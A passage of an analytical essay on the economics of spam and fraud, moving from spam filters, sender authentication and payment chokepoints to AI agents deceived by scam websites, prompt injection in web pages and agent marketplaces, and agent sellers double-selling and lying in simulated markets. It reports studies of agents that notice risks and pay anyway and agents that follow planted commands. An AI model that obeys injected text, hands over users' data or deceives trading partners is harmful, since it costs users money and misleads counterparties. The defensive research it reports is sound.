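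An ordinary filter scores the padded message as if those four words had come together by chance. Dalvi and colleagues designed a filter that works out which original messages the spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their frequencies. Suppose 50 in every 10,000 spam messages originally said just "cheap pills", and one in 10,000 honest messages contains all four words. If spam and honest mail are equally common, the odds that the padded message is spam are at least 50 to 1, so the filter blocks it.

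They tested this on 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, with the same costs as in the example.

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the new filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Padding got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The new filter caught as much spam as the ordinary filter had before padding, and it flagged no honest messages, while the ordinary filter had flagged two. A spammer who always pads never sends plain "cheap pills", so a message that says only that is more likely to be honest. The new filter did worse when spammers used synonyms, missing about a third of the spam. Of these tests, the synonym test is the closest to what a language model does when it rewrites a message.

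The design requires the filter's builder to know what the spammer loses by changing a message, and the spammer to know the filter's scores. Real spammers have to guess the scores, for example by sending test messages. The filter is also designed for only one kind of response from the spammer. When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the padding game for many rounds, it never stabilized. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer switched to others. The abandoned words then stopped being signs of spam, and the spammer went back to them. The new filter still beat the ordinary one in every round.

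### Judging the sender

Providers also judge mail by where it comes from. Blacklists of internet addresses that send spam made it hard for spammers to keep using the same server. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) explains that this helped push them towards botnets, webmail accounts and hijacked blocks of addresses. This raised their costs only slightly, since a thousand infected computers cost about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia.

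Early email also had no check on the name in the "From" line, so anyone could pose as a bank. Three standards now deal with this:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature that the recipient's provider can check against a key published by the domain.
- **DMARC** checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed either test, and lets its owner ask providers to reject mail that fails.

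Most of the burden falls on honest organisations, which have to set up and maintain all this. A scammer can pass all three tests using their own domain, and domains cost less than $1 each in bulk at the time of Levchenko and colleagues' study. The tests do stop a scammer from using the bank's exact domain, and they let providers attach complaints to the right sender.

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three standards. Gmail counts anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to its users as a bulk sender. These senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook in 2025. The rules create some extra work for honest companies, and they make spammers' domains become unusable sooner. But a scammer who sends a small number of messages from each of many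 domains can stay below the bulk limit.

### Charging in computing time

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each email. The recipient would reject any message without a solution. In a later version called hashcash, the computer tries one value after another until a calculation on the value, the recipient's address and the time gives a result that starts with enough zeros. Finding such a value takes many attempts, but the recipient can check it with one calculation. A few seconds of computing per message would hardly bother someone who sends 20 emails a day, but would be a serious problem for someone who sends millions.

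Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that people sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day from 260 million computers, or about 60 per computer after excluding mailing lists.

Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who buys computers that each cost about $1 a day to run, and who wants to earn another $1 a day from each. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email, and they thought that price could return if spam became scarce. The spammer would then need to send 2,000 emails a day from each computer. To hold each computer to that number, the puzzle has to take about 43 seconds (86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 2,000). This limit is 33 times what the average honest computer sends. However, spammers would buy fast machines, which could solve even the fairest puzzles four times as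 quickly as slow ones, so the limit for an honest sender with a slow machine is about 8 times the average.

The margin is smaller still if spammers use hijacked computers. In 2004 spammers sent about 47 billion messages a day, which a million hijacked machines could send at 47,000 each. To cut spam to 1% of honest mail, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. The average honest computer was already sending 60 a day, about a quarter of that limit.

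Many honest users send far more email than average. Records from a large British internet provider suggested that the puzzles would inconvenience between 5% and 13% of its customers, because they sent too many emails in an hour. Spammers, meanwhile, would use other people's hijacked machines to do the computing. CircleID reports that Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable.

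CircleID also describes a proposal to combine the puzzles with a sender's record. A computer that starts sending email for the first time is more than 95% likely to be sending spam, so it makes sense to set newcomers harder puzzles. But the provider then already has good reason to distrust the newcomer, even without a puzzle.

### Disconnecting the spammers' servers

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several large botnets. Complaints to the company had achieved nothing. In November 2008, the two firms that connected McColo to the internet cut it off in response to a *Washington Post* investigation. The botnets' infected computers stopped receiving instructions, and much of the world's spam stopped.

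Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blocklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Other reported drops ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures probably came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of it.

Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found something similar at a British provider with about 150,000 customers. For some customers, the provider used a simple check that rejected mail to addresses that didn't exist. Before the shutdown, this check stopped as many as 900,000 emails on some days. Afterwards it stopped about 50,000 a day. Spam caught by blacklists also fell by more than spam as a whole. The shutdown mainly removed the spam that was easiest to block, so many users would have noticed less of a change than the headlines suggested.

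According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), spam volumes started to rise again two weeks after the shutdown and were back to their old level in four months. If spam fell by 60% for two weeks and then recovered steadily, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam at the old level. Disconnecting one company achieved a lot, but the spammers could find other hosts.

### Cutting off the payments

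Levchenko and colleagues looked for something that spammers would find harder to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, traced the online shops behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Many of the shops shared a few registrars and web hosts, but they could easily switch to others. Banks were harder to replace, and just three handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

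An online shop needs a merchant account at a bank to take card payments. Opening one took days or weeks, and few banks knowingly accepted customers as risky as shops advertised by spam. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering from these shops for another four months. Many of the shops changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks they moved to was new to the researchers.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) studied what happened when companies tried to get these accounts shut down. A brand's owner placed a test order on a site that sold counterfeits, used the payment record to identify the merchant account, and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the merchant's bank. Nearly all the accounts reported this way went out of use within 30 days.

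A spammer who loses a domain loses a few dollars. Losing a merchant account is much more expensive because a bank typically holds back 10% of a risky shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A shop with sales of $1 million a month and a 180-day hold has about $600,000 at stake at any time.

| What happened after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, pharmacies (32) | Complaint, software (16) |
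| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Seller moved to a different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| Researchers could no longer buy anything | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but it's less clear that they put pharmacies out of business, since the researchers were slightly more likely to lose track of a pharmacy when nobody had complained. Complaints had a much larger effect on counterfeit software. One large software company complained about every group of sellers and about each new account the sellers opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to take them. In late 2011, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the groups selling pirated software had closed. The table contains only 16 of the software accounts, but the forum posts and the sellers' own announcements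 support the same conclusion.

The surviving sellers tried to avoid test orders. Over two years, fourteen groups of pharmacies phoned first-time buyers to check their orders. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that later built systems to block suspected investigators and shared blacklists of them. The criminals now had to do their own filtering, and they lost a sale whenever they turned away an honest customer.

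### Model-written messages

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimated that AI wrote half of the spam it examined, based on software that judges whether a text is machine-made. The share was much lower for more targeted attacks. The researchers, from Barracuda (an email security company) and two universities, also found reworded versions of the same message, which suggests that spammers were testing which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks. But Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author as saying that attackers mainly used AI to fix typos and grammar, and hadn't changed their strategies.

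Barracuda had caught all of this spam, so good grammar isn't enough to get past a modern filter. The sample can't show how many model-written messages got through.

Tests on prepared emails suggest that some filters have trouble with text that a model wrote or reworded. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that model-written phishing was more similar to honest emails than older phishing was. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an experiment in which rewording emails with a model substantially lowered the accuracy of established filters, including Gmail's and the open-source SpamAssassin. A word filter depends on spammers using different words from everyone else, and a model can easily remove that difference.

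Newer filters seem to recover at least some of the loss. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* reports that general-purpose language models match or beat classifiers trained for the job. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that even simpler classifiers can detect model-written phishing if someone cleans up the text first. That test was rather easy, though. The safety training of ChatGPT and Llama made many of the emails they wrote unconvincing, and the researchers kept only 88 of about 300. A scammer would presumably keep trying until the emails were better.

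A language model's performance as a filter also depends on its instructions. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), models that handled email on their own let through more than 97% of phishing under the worst instructions. People fall for roughly 9% to 20% of simulated phishing, according to studies the paper cites. The researchers had searched for instructions that would make the models fail, so the 97% figure isn't typical. Still, a model's good score in one test may not apply when another company's product gives it different instructions.

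These tests mostly cover the text of the message. A real email provider can also use the sender's history, the links and the sending pattern, which don't change when a model rewords a message. Filters therefore probably lose less accuracy on real mail than the tests suggest, but I haven't seen this measured.

Personalised messages are a more serious problem than polished ones. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing training. Models running on the researchers' own machines looked up each person and wrote them an individual email, for about 3 cents each. On average, 10.0% of recipients clicked, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing and 24.2% for emails that people had personalised by hand. The study measured clicks, so it doesn't show how many emails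 an ordinary filter would have stopped.

If generic emails are almost free, the scammer pays about $3 per hundred emails for six extra clicks, or 50 cents per extra click. By Laurie and Clayton's figures, a 43-second puzzle would add 0.05 cents to the cost of an email, less than 2% of the 3 cents the scammer already pays.

### Which defences still work against agents

Spam filters have always benefited from spam being sent in bulk. Once a few people report a message, the provider can block the same text for everyone else. This no longer works if a model writes a different message for each target. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* describes the same problem with attachments, where each file looks unique but does the same thing. Security teams get thousands of clues that never recur, which makes blocklists less useful.

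Scammers still reuse whatever costs them money. The attackers modelled by Czybik and colleagues wrote every email separately but reused domains across targets to avoid registering too many. A scammer might hold 1,000 different conversations and send all the victims to one mule account. If banks and users' agents share the account number and get it closed after five payments instead of 20, a $100 account costs the scammer $20 per payment instead of $5. No agent sees enough of the scam to do this alone. Sharing account numbers, phone numbers and domains also reveals less about honest people than sharing their conversations would.

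Pooling reports works best against large operations because they leave more traces. After the McColo shutdown removed some of the largest senders, Clayton found that blacklists caught a smaller share of the remaining spam. If AI lets many small scammers work independently, each will generate fewer reports before moving on.

Checking a sender's identity carries over too, with the same weakness. A signature can prove which company an agent works for, but a scammer can register a company. The signature is useful because other people can then keep a record of how that company behaves. When new identities are cheap, that record offers little protection unless newcomers face tighter limits, which also hurts honest new businesses. (They could make up for a missing record by putting down a deposit.)

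The payment chokepoint that hurt spam shops would only partly work against scammers who use AI agents. Few banks would process card payments for the spam shops, those that did held back 10% for six months, and a shop lost a lot of money when its account closed. A scammer who asks for a bank transfer can use a mule account at an ordinary bank, which doesn't hold money back, so the money can be gone within the hour. Cryptocurrency payments don't need a merchant's bank. Card payments are still a chokepoint, because the seller's bank is liable for disputed payments and so has a reason to be careful about which sellers it accepts. A user's agent could therefore refuse to pay unfamiliar sellers except by card.

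## How agents acting for users are deceived

A user's agent can fall for a scam in two ways. It can come across a fraud built for people, such as a fake shop, and pay as a person might, even while doing exactly what the user asked. Or it can obey a prompt injection, a command that an attacker planted for AI agents to read, and do something the user didn't ask for. A person who read the same text would probably ignore it.

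### Scam sites built for people

Wu and colleagues built ScamWorld mainly to see what agents do on scam websites when nobody has told them to look for fraud. They started with 88,009 web addresses that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams. Most of the pages were gone or incomplete, but they recovered 9,152 complete ones, nearly half of them from the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They used these to rebuild 363 sites, which cover 38 kinds of fraud and 26 languages.

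For each site, the agent gets an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, buying an online course or activating an investment plan. It starts on the site and can click, type and scroll. The agent counts as deceived in a run if it takes the harmful final step, usually a simulated payment, whatever it tells the user afterwards.

On many real scam sites, nothing looks wrong until the goods fail to arrive. No agent could detect such a scam in advance, so Wu and colleagues made sure a warning sign, such as a demand to pay a private individual, appeared before the final step. About half of the original pages already had one, at least in part, and they added one to the rest.

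| Model | Deceived | Stopped and warned the user | Completed the task on legitimate sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% |

Overall, the scams fooled the agents in 492 of 2,262 runs, or 22%. (GPT's low rate flatters it a little, because in a tenth of its runs it neither paid nor warned anyone.)

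Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that required a payment, but in only 2% of those that required passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. They fell for fake investments in 34% of runs and for shops that never deliver in 31%, compared with 7% for phishing pages.

The scam sites that agents found hardest to detect looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. A plausible web address under the site's own brand more than doubled the odds of deception. The usual advice to look out for imitations of famous names is less useful against these sites. An agent can notice that a strange address doesn't belong to a well-known supermarket, but it has nothing to compare an unknown shop's address with.

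Agents also seem to judge sites partly by their general look. In nearly half of the runs that ended in a warning, the agent stopped before the decisive evidence was on screen. When asked directly about a site, agents nearly always pointed to fake reviews, seals or similar decorations, but they named the fraud itself on only a third to a half of the sites. Removing the decorations raised the deception rate by 5 percentage points, though the difference could be due to chance. A scammer who expects agents to visit might do better with a plainer website.

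Nobody ran the same test on people, so 22% could be better or worse than users would do themselves. The test also leaves out phone calls and private messages, and several of the six models are their makers' smaller, cheaper ones. Some agents mentioned that they might be in a test, especially Gemini, which did so in 70% of its runs. Excluding those runs changed no model's rate by more than 8 percentage points.

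### Noticing the risk and paying anyway

In 220 of the 492 deceived runs (45%), the agent named a specific risk before it took the final step. On one site, an agent noted that it had to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus, then paid. Five of the six agents confirmed a $200 investment on another site, which promised a total return of 8,000% after 450 days and displayed a made-up endorsement from Elon Musk.

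The agents paid even though they could usually recognise these scams. When Wu and colleagues asked them directly, the agents identified 95% of the sites that had fooled them, nearly as high a share as for scam sites in general.

Wu and colleagues think the agents treated the user's request as permission. If the user asks for a rental and the site demands a deposit to a private account, the agent assumes that the user has already agreed to whatever the rental requires. In 317 of the 354 deceived runs where the agent expressed some concern, it cited the request as a reason to continue. Some agents took a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees below it. Agents that stopped often told the user that the request didn't cover the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

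Wu and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its choice. One result also fits poorly with their explanation that agents take spending limits as permission. If they did, you'd expect them to go ahead more often when the user had set a limit, but a limit made no clear difference.

The effect of the one-sentence warning supports them, though. This instruction to check before paying or sharing details cut the deception rate across three models from about 25% to between 1% and 2%. In 130 of the 132 runs where an agent had earlier named a risk and gone ahead, it now warned the user. The agents had already noticed the problem, and the instruction made clear that their task included stopping.

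Telling the same models that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no net effect. In 77 runs, a model that had been deceived gave a warning instead, but the reverse happened in 61.

The warning's cost on legitimate sites, a 3-point drop in completed tasks, amounts to five failures in 159 runs, four of them by Qwen.

A user who supervises the agent may not get a chance to step in. In 164 of the 220 runs where the agent named a risk, it did so only in its private reasoning. Deceived agents also acted quickly, typically taking two more actions between the warning sign and the final step. They opened a page with terms, reviews or contact details in only 13 of the 492 runs where they were deceived.

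### Handing over personal data

Other tests found far worse results than the 2% rate for passwords and card details. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave agents a profile of a made-up American, including a social security number, a payment card and a password, and sent them to 91 fake websites. Without privacy guidance, the four models handed over at least one highly sensitive item in 55% to 93% of sessions.

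Warnings helped less here. The strongest told the agent to stop before every submission and consider whether the site was safe. It lowered the average rate of submitting sensitive data from 73% to 49%, but Llama 4 Scout's rate fell only from 82% to 77%. With this warning, agents still submitted sensitive data in 36% of the sessions in which they had called the site suspicious, compared with 66% of those in which they had not. The paper's title comes from a message Llama wrote after submitting a social security number and a card number.

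Part of the difference is probably the age of the models. Roy and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, while ScamWorld used Haiku 5.5. The tasks differed too, since Roy and colleagues' agents carried a full set of personal data for filling in forms. But newer models still leak data in some settings. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tested twelve recent models on plain websites without hidden text or manipulative design, and found that these sites could extract data even from agents instructed not to share it. An agent's performance on one kind of site therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance on another.

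Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* describes the same gap between recognising a scam and refusing to take part. Some models identify phishing pages almost perfectly when asked, but fill in the login form when they come across such a page while handling email.

Agents also respond to different kinds of pressure than people do. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted deceptive requests on web pages and tested five agent programs, all running on the older model GPT-4o. The agents complied in 67.5% of the tests. Requests that looked like the next step of the task and requests that claimed to come from a trusted organisation worked best, both at 76%. Urgent requests worked worst, at 63%. Roy and colleagues compared pairs of sites that differed only in whether they pressured the visitor to hurry, and found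 no clear effect.

One experiment in *When Bots Take the Bait* used a course registration form. With no extra persuasion, 55% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate rose to 78% when the page described the harmful steps as part of registering for that course, and fell to 48% when it mentioned a different course. The agents accept almost anything that seems to be part of their task, a weakness ScamWorld also found, though newer models would probably resist more of these attacks.

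### Instructions hidden in a page

A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text. It is trained to follow the request and treat the page as information, but it doesn't reliably separate the two and may follow text on the page that reads like a command. An attacker can write the command in plain sight, hide it in the page's code, or make it look like a message from the system that runs the agent. The attacker doesn't need to own the website, because an advertisement on a legitimate page can carry the command.

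Prompt injection changes several terms in the profit equation. The scammer doesn't need to persuade anyone, so they spend nothing on conversation. A fake shoe shop catches only agents that are shopping for shoes, but with an injected command the scammer could try to redirect whatever payment an agent is about to make. However, the scammer earns nothing from human visitors. If agents make up 2% of a page's visitors, the scammer can profit from at most that 2%, whereas a fake shop can take money from both people and agents.

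In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues compared prompt injection with ordinary sales tricks. They simulated a market in which AI agents order from Mexican restaurants and hire building contractors, with other AI agents acting as the sellers. They gave some sellers descriptions containing fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or one of two injected commands. The simpler command told buying agents to choose that seller. The stronger one imitated an emergency alert and told them not to contact competitors.

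| Buyer's model | Fake awards, reviews and scare stories | Injected commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | almost no effect | almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | little effect | little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | little effect | some effect from the emergency alert |
| GPT-4o | some effect | often took all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | clear effect, especially awards and reviews | often took all the payments |

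The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the better ones already resisted most of the tricks. Commands did more damage than false advertising and worked best on weak models. That matters because a cheap or free shopping agent may well run on a small model. How the attacker presents the command may matter less, since Roy and colleagues found no clear difference between visible commands, hidden ones and fake system messages.

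An agent that resists manipulation can still be a careless buyer. In the same market, agents took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Sonnet, which had resisted every manipulation, took the first offer every time in some of the tests. Bansal and colleagues worry that this habit rewards sellers for speed instead of quality. It also helps scammers, because an automated seller with nothing to deliver can reply before an honest business has checked its stock.

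### Copies of Russell & Bromley

ScamWorld starts the agent on the scam site. In real life the agent has to reach the site first, and AI search can lead it there. In June 2026, Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* reported that Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, had asked ChatGPT for popular bags from Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag brand. The answer suggested products with prices and links to sources, some of which led to copies of the brand's website. Ask Silver also found a copy of the website of Dunelm, a homeware chain.

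*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* lists five scam sites, four of them posing as Russell & Bromley. National Trading Standards, the British consumer protection body that published it, says the sites take payment for goods that never arrive and get hundreds of visitors a day from AI recommendations.

According to the statement, the cause was "poisoning", in which criminals plant documents in a model's training data. The statement cites research showing that this is possible, but gives no evidence that it happened here. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT searched the web and found the copies, as an ordinary search engine might. This matters because a company can remove a bad search result much more easily than something its model has learned.

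ChatGPT showed these links to people, and neither source reports that an AI agent bought anything. But a shopping agent that relies on the same search results could easily end up at the same shops.

Fake and dubious shops appear in other chatbots' answers too. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the company Podqi with questions about 151 brands. Risky sites, which included sellers of knock-offs as well as fake shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and 9% warned against it. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary shopper would see, because some of the questions, such as where to find a brand's regional website, were especially likely to bring up risky sites. *Threat Actors are Finding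 Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a lower figure of 1.7% for malicious links, from a test in which Netcraft asked four assistants about the login pages of large banks and shops.

An agent's total risk is the chance that it reaches a scam site times the chance that it then pays. If one shopping errand in 200 leads to a fake shop, and the agent pays 31% of the time, ScamWorld's rate for shops that never deliver, about one errand in 650 ends in a loss. Losses would halve if a better search filter halved the chance of reaching a scam site, or if a more careful agent were half as likely to pay.

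### A thousand people or a thousand copies

Many users share the same model, so their agents tend to make the same mistakes. If a scam reaches 1,000 people who each independently have a 20% chance of falling for it, 200 will pay on average, and the number will usually be between 175 and 225.

Now suppose the scam reaches 1,000 identical agents. If one scam in five fools the agent, the average number of victims is still 200, but any particular scam fools all 1,000 agents or none. At $100 per victim, the expected loss is $20,000 in both cases, but with identical agents there is a one in five chance of losing $100,000.

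Real agents fall somewhere in between, because users give them different requests and a model doesn't always respond the same way twice. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' results, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then

**Standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))**

where n is the number of agents and p is the chance that each one pays. The standard deviation measures how far the number of victims typically lands from the average.

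| Correlation (ρ) | Average number who pay | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent people) | 200 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 127 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 283 |
| 1 (identical agents) | 200 | 400 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the spread. This matters most to whoever covers the losses, since a bank or insurer can plan for 200 victims much more easily than for a small chance of 1,000. The risk partly averages out over many unrelated scams. Across 100 of them, the standard deviation for identical agents would be about a fifth of the average total.

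Nobody seems to have measured this correlation directly. ScamWorld ran each model only once per task, so it can't show how often the same agent repeats a mistake. Squire's marketplace test hints that an agent may do so consistently, because the guarded buyer paid all 16 times that Kimi gave it an invented phone number. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, five programs running on the same model had similar failure rates, between 63% and 72%, though they may have failed on different tasks.

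Choosing another company's model offers only partial protection. Of the 363 sites in ScamWorld, 186 fooled none of the six models and 13 fooled all six, so even a payment system that required all six models to agree would have let those 13 through. If the models had failed independently, at the rates in the table above, about 80 sites would have fooled none of them and practically no site would have fooled all six.

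### Rehearsing on a copy

So far the average has stayed at 200, but that assumes the scammer launches scams without knowing which ones will work. A scammer who can use the same model as the targets can test scams on it first.

If a scammer tests new websites on a copy of the users' agent, and each site has a 20% chance of fooling it, the scammer needs to build five on average to find one that works. Ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. The scammer then launches only the site that worked. If the users' agents behave exactly like the copy, the deception rate against them rises from 20% to 100%.

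Scammers can rehearse attacks on agents at little cost. An agent in ScamWorld needed only about three actions per task, and the framework behind *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* can generate thousands of sites in hours. Scammers have always tried out different messages on people, but with a private copy of a model they can run trials without using up real targets or risking a report to the police.

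A scammer doesn't have to know which model a target uses. The hardest fifth of the sites in ScamWorld caused 67% of the deceived runs, which implies that these sites fooled agents in nearly three quarters of runs, compared with about 9% for the rest. A scammer who tested designs on several models and kept the most deceptive fifth could therefore expect a much higher deception rate than the 22% average. The gain would be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, since some sites are in the hardest fifth by luck and wouldn't do as well a second time.

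A rehearsal can still mislead the scammer. A company may add its own instructions or checks to a model, and a scammer who tests only the plain version won't see them. Users also give their agents different requests and spending limits. But the scammer can often sign up for the shopping service the targets use and rehearse on that.

### One fix for everyone

The usual reply is that shared weaknesses are also easier to repair. A company that runs an agent for 1,000 users can change it once for all of them, whereas teaching 1,000 people to recognise a scam means reaching each of them, and some will forget. The sentence used in ScamWorld removed nearly all of the deception for the three models tested, and adding one like it to every user's request would take very little work.

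A fix helps more the sooner it comes. Suppose a scam that fools every copy of an agent would reach 1,000 users evenly over ten days. If the company fixes the agent after two days, the scam stops working on every copy, but 200 users have already lost money, the same number as among the independent people. Fewer users than independent people lose money if the fix comes sooner, and more do if it comes later.

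Some scams go unnoticed for a long time. A customer of a fake shop may wait two weeks for the parcel before complaining, and by then the scammer could have reached all 1,000 agents. The company would do better to look for weaknesses before anyone loses money. It too can rehearse scams against the agent, and it has the advantage of knowing the instructions it gave the agent and being able to read the agent's private reasoning, where most of the concerns in ScamWorld appeared.

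A simple warning also might not keep working. The ScamWorld sites imitate scams that criminals designed for people, and nobody adapted them to get past an agent that had received the warning. A scammer could rehearse against the warned agent just as they could against the unwarned one. The weaker results that Roy and colleagues got from their warnings are another reason for doubt.

A separate check on the agent's actions may be harder to deceive. *When Bots Take the Bait* tested one that compares each risky action with the user's request before the agent can act. For example, it can stop an agent from sending a form to an address that differs by one letter from the one the user gave. The check reduced successful attacks by up to 78% on average and made the agents about 8% slower. Roy and colleagues also recommend checking what the agent is about to submit, because so many of their agents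 stated a suspicion and then ignored it. For payments, Wu and colleagues suggest checking the important terms, such as who receives the money and whether the charge will recur, before the final step.

Central fixes also reach only the agents that a company controls. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers have to install the update themselves, and while any of them still use the old version, a scammer can keep a copy to practise scams on.

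## Fraud between trading agents

When a user's agent buys from another agent, the seller usually knows more about the goods than the buyer does. In a 1970 paper on "lemons" (bad used cars), the economist George Akerlof showed how this can ruin a market even for honest sellers. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will only pay what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they leave the market. The average car left for sale is worse, so buyers offer even less, until there may be only lemons for sale.

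Ratings normally deter sellers from cheating. A seller who cheats makes more on one sale but loses later sales once the bad review appears, so cheating is unprofitable if the lost sales are worth more than the extra gain. Ratings only deter a seller who wants to keep trading under the same name. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on eBay in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site.

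### One item, several buyers

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand marketplace where AI agents buy and sell for invented users. Each of the 100 agents starts with a personality, a few items sampled from real eBay listings, and something to buy. The agents search, haggle, arrange meetings or shipments, and rate each other.

The researchers first ran three such markets for 30 simulated days, each with a single model behind all 100 agents. They then copied the saved markets, assigned 20 of the agents to one of five models, and ran each copy for another week. In each copy, the 20 agents had ordinary instructions, extra sales targets with deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders. Testing every combination of market, model and instructions took 45 one-week runs.

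The ordinary instructions required agents to be truthful and to list only what they owned, but all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, 71 times in total. One seller, run by GPT-5.4-mini, relisted a wall charger it had already sold. It agreed to sell the charger to three more people, then made counter-offers to another three. The platform recorded the three agreed sales as completed.

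Much of this looks like bad bookkeeping. The marketplace doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so the agent has to keep track of its own promises. In 24 of the 71 attempts, the seller considered the double promise in its written reasoning. In 32 it didn't, and the other 15 had no written reasoning. Careless double sales need a different remedy from deliberate ones. A platform could prevent most of the careless ones by taking an item off the market once the seller accepts an offer.

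Sales targets made the problem worse, although the extra instructions contained no request to break the rules. With targets, the 20 agents agreed to 18% more sales than under ordinary instructions, but their attempts to promise one item twice rose by 51%, from 71 to 107.

### Orders to cheat

Agents ordered to exploit others were told to list goods they didn't own and to exaggerate the condition of goods they did own. The table shows the share of agreed sales that the platform recorded as completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated.

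| Model running the seller | Ordinary instructions | Orders to exploit others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Under ordinary instructions, nearly 90% of these sales involved an item that had already gone to another buyer. When ordered to exploit others, GPT-5.4 also lied outright far more often. Its attempts at a false listing rose from 4 to 746, while GPT-5.5's fell from 12 to 5. The prompt still contained the honesty rules, so the agents had contradictory instructions, which the two models handled differently. As with Squire's marketplace sellers, a low rate of fraud in one model offers little protection when scammers can choose another.

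Average earnings rose from about $20 to $33 per agent per week, and roughly 70% of the increase came from sales of goods the sellers had never owned. Buyers had almost no chance of detecting this fraud. They could inspect an item at a meeting before confirming the purchase, but the inspection tool returned a quality value stored with the listing instead of checking the item. That value matched what the seller had advertised in 16,357 of 16,396 inspections.

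Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings, assuming that inspections had exposed bad goods and buyers had refused them. Average earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under orders to cheat, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the original increase depends on leaving out a few sales with implausibly high recorded costs.

The buyers' agents did use good information when they had it. In 38 deals under the orders to cheat, the inspection tool happened to return a lower quality than advertised. Buyers cancelled 31 of these deals and completed six. Agents also sometimes claimed to have reviews they didn't have, but no other agent relied on these claims, probably because agents could look up the real profiles.

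### Buyers who go back to cheats

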